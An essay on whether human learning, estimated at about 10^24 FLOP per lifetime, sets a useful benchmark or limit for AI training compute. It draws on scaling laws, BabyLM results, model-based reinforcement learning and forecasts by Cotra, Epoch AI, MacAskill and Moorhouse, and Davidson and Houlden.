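The computation for a training run includes running a learning algorithm but not the research that found it. Evolution did that research over hundreds of millions of years, and each child inherits the results through the genome and only has to do the training. Developers are in the same position once they have the right program. If the inheritance is mainly an algorithm and some reward rules, 10^24 FLOP can be the right figure for a training run, however much computation evolution used to find them.

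Researchers would still have to find the program, but they don't have to search as evolution did. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to source code, with human programmers in place of natural selection. He expects programmers to use automated trial and error for some settings, but to design and understand the main algorithm themselves. Natural selection is also slow because it gets its feedback from how many offspring an animal leaves, whereas standard AI training calculates how to change every weight. Zador accepts that artificial evolution might be much faster than natural evolution.

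If developers can't design the learning algorithm and have to search for it blindly, they would need to repeat at least some of evolution's search. If judging each candidate took a full human lifetime of learning, testing 100,000 of them would take 10^29 FLOP, which is Forethought's estimate for a human-level training run with present methods. If tests at a ten-thousandth of that scale were reliable, the same search would take 10^25 FLOP. Some reward signals could require a similar search. Social instincts, for example, may be too complex to write by hand, though curiosity may be simple enough.

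Developers would also have to use data or simulation to train a network in any inherited knowledge that nobody can write down as code. This would count as training compute, so the first human-level system could need well over 10^24 FLOP even with a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Later systems could start from a copy of the trained weights.

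## Learning from less data and learning with less computation

The best-known evidence that people learn more efficiently than machines concerns data. By adulthood a person has heard and read something like 10^8 words, while developers train the largest language models on tens of trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that these models process. People therefore have much better data efficiency, meaning that they gain more capability per example. The argument from human learning needs an advantage in training efficiency, the capability gained per FLOP, and the two can come apart:

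training compute = number of examples × FLOP per example

If a learner needs a thousandth of the examples but uses a thousand times as much computation on each, it saves no computation.

Google trained PaLM on about 780 billion tokens with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 3 × 10^12 FLOP per token. On the middle estimate, a person's brain performs 10^24 FLOP while the person takes in 10^8 words. That is 10^16 FLOP per word, about 3,000 times PaLM's figure per token. In total, the person uses about two-fifths of PaLM's compute and roughly an 8,000th of its text.

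Most of the brain's computation has nothing to do with language, so 10^16 FLOP isn't the amount of compute used to learn a word. But the argument compares AI training with all of the brain's computation over a lifetime. An adult can also do many things that PaLM couldn't, so people do seem to have some advantage in compute. The size of that advantage depends on how much compute present methods would need to produce an adult's competence, which we can't work out by counting words.

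### What a child takes in

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading open models train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, or 75,000 to 200,000 times as many. Patel thinks the largest models may use hundreds of trillions, and puts the ratio of model to human data close to a million.

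But children also see, hear and touch things. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2024 lecture that a four-year-old has taken in far more data than any language model:

2 × 10^6 optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

He compared this with a training set of 10^13 tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. By this count, the child has received 57 times as much data as the model.

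LeCun's figure of 10 bytes per second for each fibre is probably too high. Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second through a million fibres. That is 10 bits per second for each fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps a fifth to the information from the first.

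| Up to about age 12 | LeCun's assumptions | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per second from each fibre | 80 | 10 |
| Fibres, allowing for overlap between the eyes | 2 million | 1.2 million |
| Total bits per second | 1.6 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^7 |
| Total over 2 × 10^8 waking seconds | 4,000 terabytes | 300 terabytes |

A training set of 40 trillion tokens takes up 80 terabytes at two bytes per token. A good compression program could shrink that to around 20 terabytes, since much of any text is predictable. Even on the lower estimate of visual data, a twelve-year-old's eyes have delivered between 4 and 15 times as much data as the text used to train a leading model.

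Most of this visual data is repetition. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calls the raw bitrate meaningless for this reason, giving the example of someone sitting in a room staring at a computer screen. Image models can represent a whole picture with a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel estimates that a person's total experience by adulthood, across all the senses, amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. That would narrow the gap with a model trained on 40 trillion tokens to roughly 100 to 4,000 times.

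Blind and deafblind people are the strongest evidence that the extra sensory data isn't what makes humans capable. Vision supplies the great majority of sensory data, yet people who are blind from birth are about as competent as anyone else, except at tasks that depend on sight. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still have fully general intelligence. Gwern is a little more cautious, writing that deafness and blindness can make people much worse at language tasks but often leave their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, normal.

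This is strong evidence that the volume of sensory data doesn't explain the gap. It doesn't show that a person could learn from text alone, because a deafblind child still explores by touch and has people to teach them. Children can also choose what to investigate, which in theory is far more efficient than learning from whatever they happen to encounter. But Gwern points out that they often choose badly, for example by watching the same video hundreds of times.

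### How much data a larger model saves

The brain's size may also explain why people learn from less data than AI models do. Larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters, so the brain is about twenty times as large if a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much more in 2022, in a study named after their model, Chinchilla. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and summarised the results in one formula:

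L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little data. The constants A and B set the sizes of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly the terms shrink as N and D grow. The study's estimates were 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b.

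Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with a fixed budget a developer who wants more parameters has to use less data. The best division is the one at which a 1% increase in either would lower the loss by the same amount:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

At this compute-optimal point the parameter penalty is b/a times the data penalty, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now suppose the developer makes the model infinitely large. The parameter penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow to equal the old total without raising the loss. The smaller amount of data, D′, is the amount at which

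B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

and the saving is therefore

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the DeepMind data in 2024 and estimated exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which reduce the saving to a factor of about 7.

The same formula gives the extra computation needed for smaller savings in data. Each row below uses the original exponents and compares a compute-optimal model with a larger one that reaches the same loss.

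| Data used | Parameters needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| half | 2.4 times as many | 1.2 times as much |
| a quarter | 12 times as many | 3.1 times as much |
| an eighth | 12,000 times as many | 1,500 times as much |

In every row, the model needs less data but more compute. A model with twenty times the parameters, the figure Patel uses for the brain, would need 20–25% of the data and more than four times the compute.

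The 8.5-fold limit applies to a model that starts out compute-optimal, with about twenty training tokens per parameter. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers who want models that are cheap to run now use around 2,000 tokens per parameter. Such a model is far too small for its data, and by the formula an infinitely large one could match it with about a 200th of the text. But Patel's rough figures for frontier models are 5 trillion parameters and tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That range includes twenty tokens per parameter, so a saving of about 8.5-fold is more relevant to them.

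Patel concludes that humans must be on a different scaling curve, since they need thousands to millions of times less data than today's models, and making a model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs only by a factor of about ten. This is a convincing argument that enlarging today's models won't close the gap. It is weaker evidence that the brain uses some unknown kind of learning, because the exponents describe one training recipe and can change with it. When Kim and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed 200 million tokens and tuned the training settings for each model size, they measured a parameter exponent of 1.02 instead of 0.34. That number can't simply replace a in the formula, which describes models that see each token once, but it came from adjusting familiar settings, without any new theory of learning.

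The formula also leaves out things that help people learn. People bring inherited biases and years of experience to each new task. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, replays recent events during rest and sleep, so a person may learn from the same event several times. These factors and the brain's size could together explain much of the gap, but replay and size both require more computation.

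### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report on 32 models in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. The main track allowed 100 million words of training text, and a smaller track allowed 10 million. In both, a model could see at most ten times its track's word limit, counting repetitions. The organisers introduced this cap partly because extra passes through the text had raised scores the year before, giving teams with more compute an advantage.

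Some of the models trained on 100 million words were about as good as Llama 70B, a far larger model, at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They did worse than both Llama and people on a broader set of language-understanding tasks. The organisers also found that the contest's models couldn't reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt. Other researchers have seen the mechanism behind that ability develop only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

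Yearly progress was uneven. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. GPT-BERT's best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, compared with 58.4 for the new winner. In the smaller track, the new winner scored 58.3, compared with 57.3 for the best version of GPT-BERT. Many teams presented the text in a child-like order, from easy to hard, but the most successful teams changed the model's design or what it had to predict.

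Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between training compute and score in either track, so better data efficiency didn't consistently require more or less computation. Based on the published settings, training the larger GPT-BERT took about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the human lifetime figure. These models were trained on about as many words as a child encounters, but with far less computation than a child's brain performs, so we can infer little from their weaknesses about what a machine could learn from 10^8 words with 10^24 FLOP.

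*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a 2026 contest with the same limits for English and a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. On 8 September 2026, a model from Qiushi Engine, an automated research system at Zhejiang University, had the top score in the 10-million-word track. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's average over nine measures as 42.25, against 41.80 for the best outside entry. Part of the method was to restate passages more compactly, which left room for more material within the word limit. Producing the restatements takes extra computation, so this isn't evidence of learning with less computation. On everyday physical reasoning, the leading models still scored between 36 and 41, close to the 37.5 expected from guessing.

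Kim and colleagues studied training with scarce data and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to equal Patel's figure for a human upbringing. With the usual training method, adding parameters or passes through the text eventually made predictions worse, because the models fitted their training text too closely. The team prevented this by raising weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, to up to about thirty times its usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions.

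Five such models, with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual recipe would have done with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size gave an estimated limit of 5.17 times. The 3.75-fold gain took thousands of times the compute of a compute-optimal run on the same text. At the compute-optimal ratio of twenty tokens per parameter, 200 million tokens would call for a model with 10 million parameters, while these five had 7 billion between them and went through the text repeatedly.

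The team could then train one small model to imitate a group of eight, keeping 83% of the benefit of averaging. The small model takes less computation to run than the group, but producing it still requires training the eight. In a separate test on mathematical text, eight copies of an existing model, each given 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three sets of problems. A single copy given 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Two passes by all eight copies would process 64 billion tokens, so the method uses less training compute than the single copy only if it needs no more than two passes.

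Another way to use more compute is to have the model do more computation on each token. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, ran text through the same block of network layers 16 or 24 times, which adds computation without adding many parameters. On 10 million words, this raised the average score on three tests from 45.1 to 45.8. On 100 million words, the larger of two recursive models scored 63.9, while an ordinary model three times its size scored 63.5. Gülbahar and colleagues write that compute efficiency was not their goal, and their best model used substantially more compute. When they used the same additional FLOP to give ordinary models more passes over the data, the scores fell, which suggests that extra computation can make up for limited data, but only with a suitable method.

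Zitong Yang and colleagues (2025) also used extra computation to make up for limited data, in a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They found pairs of related documents in a fixed collection, trained a model to write one from the other, and used that model to generate new training text. The extra computation went into these three steps. The method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that twenty times as much original text would have brought.

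There is at least one exception to this pattern. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. To predict the next state, the model had to work out each grid's hidden rule. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that started from scratch, so the method reduced both the text and the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. These savings are still far smaller than several orders of magnitude.

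Until recently, developers had little reason to look for methods that learn more from less data, because web text was plentiful and adding new text was usually cheaper than learning more from the old. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text now grows by 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining quadruples each year. Some of the present gap in data efficiency between AI and humans therefore exists because closing it wasn't worth the effort. But the growing pressure to use less text is no reason to expect training to use less compute. When data is scarce and compute is abundant, it makes sense to use more compute to get by with less data.

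### Practising inside a learned model

A person can imagine the result of an action without carrying it out. In model-based reinforcement learning, the corresponding AI method, a program learns to predict the results of its actions and then uses those predictions to plan or practise.

The Atari 100k benchmark measures how quickly such programs learn. It allows about two hours of play on each of 26 old video games and uses a scale on which random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. EfficientZero, the program in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), was the first to beat the human player on mean and median score, with a median of 1.16. It outscored the human player in 14 of the 26 games. DQN, an earlier program from DeepMind, had a median of 0.96 after 500 times as much play.

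*EfficientZero V2* (2024) raised the median to 1.29 and the mean to 2.43. Before each move, the program tries several possible actions in its learned model and searches the promising ones further. It also reanalyzes old play with its latest model, so it can keep learning from the same two hours as it improves.

The program beats the human player in 15 games, and some of its wins are overwhelming. It scores about 62,000 in Asterix, where the human has 8,500. It also fails badly at others:

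| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human player |
|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 100 | about 70,000 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |

Most of the games the program loses involve long waits for a reward or systematic exploration of a maze. Experiments by Dubey and colleagues confirmed that a person who sees a ladder or a monster has some idea of what to do about it, while the program has to learn this from a few rewards. Two hours was enough for the program where points came quickly, but not enough to make up for its lack of prior knowledge.

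EfficientZero V2 scores higher than its predecessor and simulates fewer moves, so by that measure it also saves compute. But it does far more computation per frame of play than a program that simply reacts to the screen. It avoids needing more data mainly by planning and re-examining old games.

Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) applied the idea to Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build in a large open world. It learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised entirely inside its own simulation. It was the first program to obtain diamonds, a task that takes thousands of decisions in sequence, without acting in the real game during training. Earlier programs used 100 times as much recorded data and did considerably worse. Dreamer 4 could also learn most of the effects of its actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the player's keyboard and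 mouse inputs.

This again saved data by using more computation. Every imagined step requires running a large video model, whereas a recording of the real game already contains the next frame. Simulated practice is most useful where real experience is slow, expensive or dangerous. It reduces total compute only if the better lessons save more computation than the simulation uses.

### What the data gap implies for compute

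One view is that the gap in data efficiency has mostly ordinary causes. People bring years of experience to a new task, their brains are larger than today's models, and they probably plan and replay past experiences in ways that language models don't. Developers know roughly how to give models each of these advantages, but most of the methods use more compute per example. On this view, people's ability to learn from less data is no reason to expect that training will need little compute, and a training run for human-level AI probably needs at least a thousand times as much compute as the best consumer graphics card could provide.

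Byrnes disagrees and guesses that a single gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. He bases this mainly on an estimate of how much computation the brain performs, and only slightly on data efficiency, so a complete explanation of the data gap would not affect most of his argument. The same is true of the argument from 10^24 FLOP, which depends on how much the brain computes in thirty years, regardless of how many words it hears.

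Byrnes also objects to treating replay and repeated passes over the same data as ways of matching human data efficiency. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. Also, people who are replaying a memory usually aren't paying attention to anything else, so human replay replaces new experience rather than adding to it.

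Byrnes's point about AlphaZero is clearly right for compute, because an imagined game uses FLOP just as a real one does. His point about human replay is less certain. Some replay happens during sleep, when there is little new experience to displace. Replay could also run unconsciously and much faster than the original events, though Byrnes finds this implausible. Either way, the lifetime figure already includes any computation the brain uses for replay.

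The two sides also disagree about what the brain's size explains. Byrnes rejects the view that the brain is like an enormous language model, whose size explains both why it needs so little data and why AI hasn't caught up, though he grants that the view is consistent. He points out that people keep learning throughout life, that they plan with a model of the world, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. These differences make it plausible that the brain learns by another method, but they don't establish that the method uses less compute, since planning and continual learning are among the things that increase the compute current programs need per example.

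Gwern proposes that the brain may achieve both kinds of efficiency by being a vastly oversized network that learns in very large steps from a small and varied set of experiences. Such a network would perform poorly for a long time, which would fit the length of human childhood, and then settle on solutions that apply very broadly. He thinks developers could test this by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, but he considers his proposal unlikely.

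The disagreement is most concrete in the case of driving. Patel notes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo and Tesla have used enormously more, even if the teenager's sixteen years of everyday experience count as training. This is partly because the software has to fit in the car. Tesla's current on-board computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses, and under the Chinchilla scaling law, a model that small needs more data to match a larger one.

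Byrnes replies that a fair test would give a machine the same preparation as the teenager. The machine would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then practice for 30 hours in a real car. He believes no existing learning algorithm could pass this test at any size. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

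A defender of the ordinary explanation accepts that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but sees a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's on-board computer. Even at 25 hours of driving a week, two years is 2,600 hours, nearly 90 times Byrnes's 30 hours. Nobody has yet run either experiment.

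## The human figure as a limit in AI forecasts

Anyone who forecasts falling training costs has to decide where the fall stops, and several forecasters have turned to human learning for an answer. With the lifetime figure as the human cost, the formula for headroom becomes:

headroom down to human efficiency = log₁₀(training compute of a human-level AI with current methods ÷ 10^24)

Only the 10^24 figure comes from the brain. The other number is a forecast too, because nobody has trained a system that matches an adult at everything, and forecasters disagree about it even more than about the brain. The table gives the headroom in orders of magnitude (OOMs) for four possible values of that number. The middle column uses the usual lifetime figure, and the outer columns use the two ends of Carlsmith's plausible range.

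| Training compute of a human-level AI | If a lifetime takes 10^22 FLOP | If it takes 10^24 | If it takes 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10^29 FLOP | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 14 | 12 | 10 |

Moving from the left column to the right removes 4 orders of magnitude, but moving from the top row to the bottom adds 10. Two people who accept the same estimate of the brain can still disagree about whether training could become a hundred or a trillion times as efficient before it matches a person, because they differ on how inefficient present methods are.

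The headroom over "current methods" also depends on the year those methods date from. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about threefold each year. Over six years, that rate would reduce the compute by a factor of 729, or nearly 3 OOMs. A system that would have taken 10^36 FLOP with the methods of 2020 would take about 10^33 with those of 2026, and the headroom would be about 9 OOMs instead of 12.

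### Cotra's separate limits

In her 2020 report, Cotra gave each of her six anchors its own starting requirement, halving time and maximum improvement. Three differ mainly in their horizon, how long a neural network has to work before anyone can tell whether it did well. For the genome anchor, she assumed a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median in 2020 | Halving time | Maximum improvement | Median by 2100 |
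|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 10^26 FLOP |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 3 × 10^31 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 10^36 |

All of these numbers are approximate. The short-horizon median, for instance, falls by about 1.5 OOMs, which Cotra rounds to 2.

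None of the six medians falls to 10^24 in any year. The lifetime anchor comes closest, but even in 2100 it requires a hundred times as much computation as a human upbringing. Cotra's thousandfold multiplication and her exclusion of very low estimates put its starting median 4 orders of magnitude above the human figure, and she allows research to reduce it by at most 2. These are medians, so the lower part of her distribution comes closer to the human figure.

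The floor is harder to defend than the starting point. The methods of 2020 may well have been far less efficient than the brain, but the brain is evidence that a more efficient learner is possible. A lasting floor at 10^26 FLOP needs some reason why engineers could never remove the last factor of 100. One reason might be that chips need more computation than the brain to do the same work. Cannell's estimate for training a human-level system on GPUs runs from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, so Cotra's floor is at the top of his range.

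Cotra's limits also allow less progress than they appear to. The evolution anchor gets the largest reduction, 5 orders of magnitude, but this only lowers it from 10^41 to 10^36 FLOP, a trillion times the 10^24 FLOP estimated for a human lifetime. If that estimate is right and developers could write down what the genome contributes, the requirement could fall by 17 orders of magnitude. Cotra's smaller reduction makes sense only if developers would still have to repeat most of evolution's search.

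The lifetime limit has also had an early test. If the compute needed for training halved every 3.5 years, as Cotra assumed, efficiency would take about 23 years to improve by two orders of magnitude, but that pace has proved too slow. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate of threefold a year, it would take just over four years. If that rate has held since 2020, then by about 2024 general training methods had improved by the full two orders of magnitude that Cotra allowed.

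### A single ceiling in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model that links spending on AI to automation and growth. One of its assumptions, which users can change, is the maximum factor by which better software could ever multiply the value of a FLOP. Epoch AI thinks such a maximum very probably exists, because many standard algorithms already run as fast, for large inputs, as mathematicians have proved possible. But those proofs concern well-defined problems such as sorting a list, not how much computation it takes to learn to be a competent adult, so the maximum has to be estimated from rougher arguments. GATE uses 10^5, based partly on a comparison with the brain.

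The maximum slows progress long before software reaches it. If S is software efficiency, S₀ its starting value and S_max its highest possible value, then at each moment

growth of S = growth without a limit × (log S_max − log S) ÷ (log S_max − log S₀)

The fraction on the right is the share of the possible improvement, counted in OOMs, that remains. If the maximum gain is 10^5, software that has improved by 1 OOM grows at 80% of the rate it would have without a limit, and software that has improved by 4 OOMs grows at 20%.

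A simplified case shows how much the choice of maximum matters. Suppose that without any limit, research would improve efficiency by half an OOM every year. (In GATE this rate changes with research spending.) The total improvement would be:

| Maximum gain | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 OOMs | 3.2 OOMs | 4.3 OOMs |
| 12 OOMs | 4.1 OOMs | 6.8 OOMs |
| No limit | 5 OOMs | 10 OOMs |

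Raising the limit from 5 OOMs to 12 adds less than 1 OOM to the forecast in the first decade and about 2.5 by the end of the second. A large error in the limit therefore causes only a small error in a forecast of the next few years, as long as the limit isn't already close. These figures depend on the assumption that progress slows in proportion to the distance covered. If research continued at full speed until it reached the limit, both limits would give the same result for the whole first decade.

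A maximum gain of 10^5 matches human efficiency only if a human-level system would initially require 10^29 FLOP. GATE's users choose how much effective compute it takes to automate essentially every task in the economy. If they choose 10^29 FLOP, better software can reduce the physical compute required to 10^24, the same amount as one human upbringing. If they choose 10^36, the requirement can never fall below 10^31, or ten million upbringings. Automating every task demands more than any one person could learn, so it could reasonably take more compute than a single lifetime. But if the limit is based on the brain, a higher initial requirement should come with a larger possible gain.

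Epoch AI acknowledges that describing software with one efficiency number is another simplification, because a new method may save a lot of compute in a large training run and almost none in a small one. A single maximum for efficiency can't reflect this difference.

### Human efficiency as a point along the way

Other forecasters use the same comparison but don't expect progress to stop there. MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Forethought, use 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6. They cite estimates of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which is about 11,000 times as much. Another increase of that size would give 2.3 × 10^29. So the number comes from extending a trend in spending and hardware, and neither paper derives it from what a human-level system would need.

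MacAskill and Moorhouse write that language models seem to learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, but their calculation gives that ratio only for a model that has human abilities and takes 10^29 FLOP to train. If developers reached human-level ability at 10^27 FLOP, the ratio would be 1,000, and if they needed more than 10^29, it would be more than 100,000.

They use the distance to a limit to estimate roughly how long a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the methods for training better AI, might last. Diminishing returns could end the loop anywhere short of the limit. If every stopping point up to a limit of 5 orders of magnitude were equally likely, the expected improvement would be 2.5 orders of magnitude, or about eight doublings. But they think the true limit is probably far beyond the brain's efficiency.

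Whether human learning is a limit would matter in only one of their two scenarios for the next decade. In the moderate scenario, which has no feedback loop, training efficiency doubles every year and improves about a thousandfold, ending 2 OOMs short of human learning. In the rapid scenario, efficiency improves eightfold every year and a billionfold in total. It would cover the 5 OOMs to human learning in about five and a half years and then go 4 OOMs further, which is impossible if human learning is the limit.

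A later paper from the same group, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starts from a more specific AI system, one that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The paper assumes that training this system takes 10^28 FLOP, 4 orders of magnitude more than the 10^24 FLOP estimated for human learning. Because both figures are uncertain, it widens the gap to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. It then adds another 4 to 10 for improvements beyond the brain, but counts these as greater capability from the same compute. They therefore don't imply that a human-level system could be trained with far less than 10^24 FLOP.

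A company with hardware that performs 10^21 FLOP/s could complete the 10^28 FLOP training run in about four months. If the AI were as productive per FLOP as a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s, the same hardware could then run the equivalent of a million people. A company with 1,000 researchers could give each of them about 1,000 human equivalents, close to the 900 that 30 copies at 30 times human speed would provide.

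Both papers need this assumption of equal productivity because developers can use less compute to train a model and more to run it. A less thoroughly trained model can often match a better one by working longer on each problem or making many attempts. Epoch AI estimates that, up to a point, running a model with 10 to 100 times as much compute can replace about a tenfold increase in training compute.

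Suppose an AI that took 10^28 FLOP to train could match a human expert, but only by using 100 times as much computation as the expert's brain. To match the expert using the same amount of computation as the brain, it would need 10 to 100 times as much training. The real gap in training efficiency would be 5 to 6 orders of magnitude, while the formula gives 4. If the AI could match the expert with less computation than the brain uses, the formula would overstate the gap.

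### The gap at the end of 2026

Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have had to guess how much today's models use. In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a note by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to the note, most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. The total includes training after pretraining, according to a post on the forum LessWrong by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

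If one of these models were equivalent to a competent adult, the gap would be at most 2 orders of magnitude. If an upbringing takes 10^26 FLOP, the high end of Carlsmith's range, there would be no gap, and an equivalent model trained with less compute would already learn more efficiently than a person.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes important possible exceptions to "most", since Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. In Nesov's hypothetical example, Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 2.5 OOMs above the human figure. If methods developed since then are about three times as efficient, a model with the same abilities would now need 10^26 FLOP, or 2 OOMs above the human figure. Nesov also suspects that one of the smaller models may have learned partly from a larger one, in which case some of the computation behind its abilities would be counted only in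 the larger model's total.

According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes many recent capability gains to better algorithms and says Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do. If Anthropic is right, less efficient developers have more room to improve before they match the efficiency of human learning.

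If human efficiency is a limit, the disclosure suggests that less improvement remains than Forethought's 5 OOMs implied. A developer who reaches a given ability with a tenth of the expected compute is already 1 OOM closer to the brain's efficiency. So the same news can make capable AI seem nearer and also lower estimates of how much further training compute could fall.

### Which human abilities count

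The 2-OOM gap applies only to abilities that the models have. Leading models in 2026 surpass experts in some fields and fall short of ordinary people in others. When a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP matches people at a skill, 10^26 FLOP is enough to learn that skill, so the gap is at most 2 OOMs. When a model trained with about 10^26 FLOP can't do something most adults can, its methods either need more compute for that skill or can't produce it with any amount. Assuming that the developers tried to teach the skill, the gap is then more than 2 OOMs, but its size is unknown.

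The Atari program EfficientZero V2 is a small example. Judged by its win in Asterix, its methods already exceed the human standard, but its failure in Private Eye does not show how much more training they would need to reach it.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that researchers can't properly average such results into an overall level of ability and measure how far it is from the human level. AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which always represents the same amount of warming. A benchmark score measures something related to capability, and a steady rise in the score can correspond to an uneven rise in the ability itself. So "a human-level AI", the quantity in the numerator of the formula, doesn't refer to a point on any measurable scale.

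Kaplan's note includes one measure that developers can follow from model to model, the pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text. He considers it an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two models with the same loss can therefore have very different abilities, and no particular loss corresponds to an adult's competence.

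Forecasters choose different targets for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse define artificial general intelligence as performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* requires only that the AI can do AI research, so an AI could meet this standard and still be unable to run a restaurant kitchen. GATE's highest level of automation covers essentially all the work in the economy. Each target would need its own estimate of training compute, yet all of these forecasters compare their estimates with the same figure of 10^24 FLOP for the computation one person's brain performs while growing up.

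One person is also a poor comparison for a language model because the model's knowledge is much broader. MacAskill and Moorhouse remark that the best models of early 2023 already had more general knowledge than any living person. If it took 100 specialists to match what a model knows, and each specialist's upbringing took 10^24 FLOP, the human total would be 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then have learned as efficiently as the specialists. This overstates the computation humans need, because all 100 would separately have learned to see, walk and speak. But comparing the model with a single specialist leaves out what it knows about the other 99 fields.

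But breadth doesn't make up for missing abilities. An AI company that wanted to replace its researchers would gain little from a model that knew a hundred fields but couldn't tell which experiments were worth running. If developers can add that judgment with very little extra training, the first system able to replace researchers might take about 10^26 FLOP, and the gap would be near 2 orders of magnitude. If the system takes ten thousand times as much training, the gap would be near 6.

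## How far learning could improve beyond the brain

A developer who matched the efficiency of human learning might still improve on it, since the brain need not be the best possible learner. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives the most detailed estimate of how much room for improvement is left. They listed seven things that hold the brain back, guessed how much an AI would gain by escaping each one, and multiplied the guesses together.

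| What holds the brain back | Possible gain | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data for its size | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| Little time spent on relevant learning | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Poor data quality | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Physical constraints on wiring and signals | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
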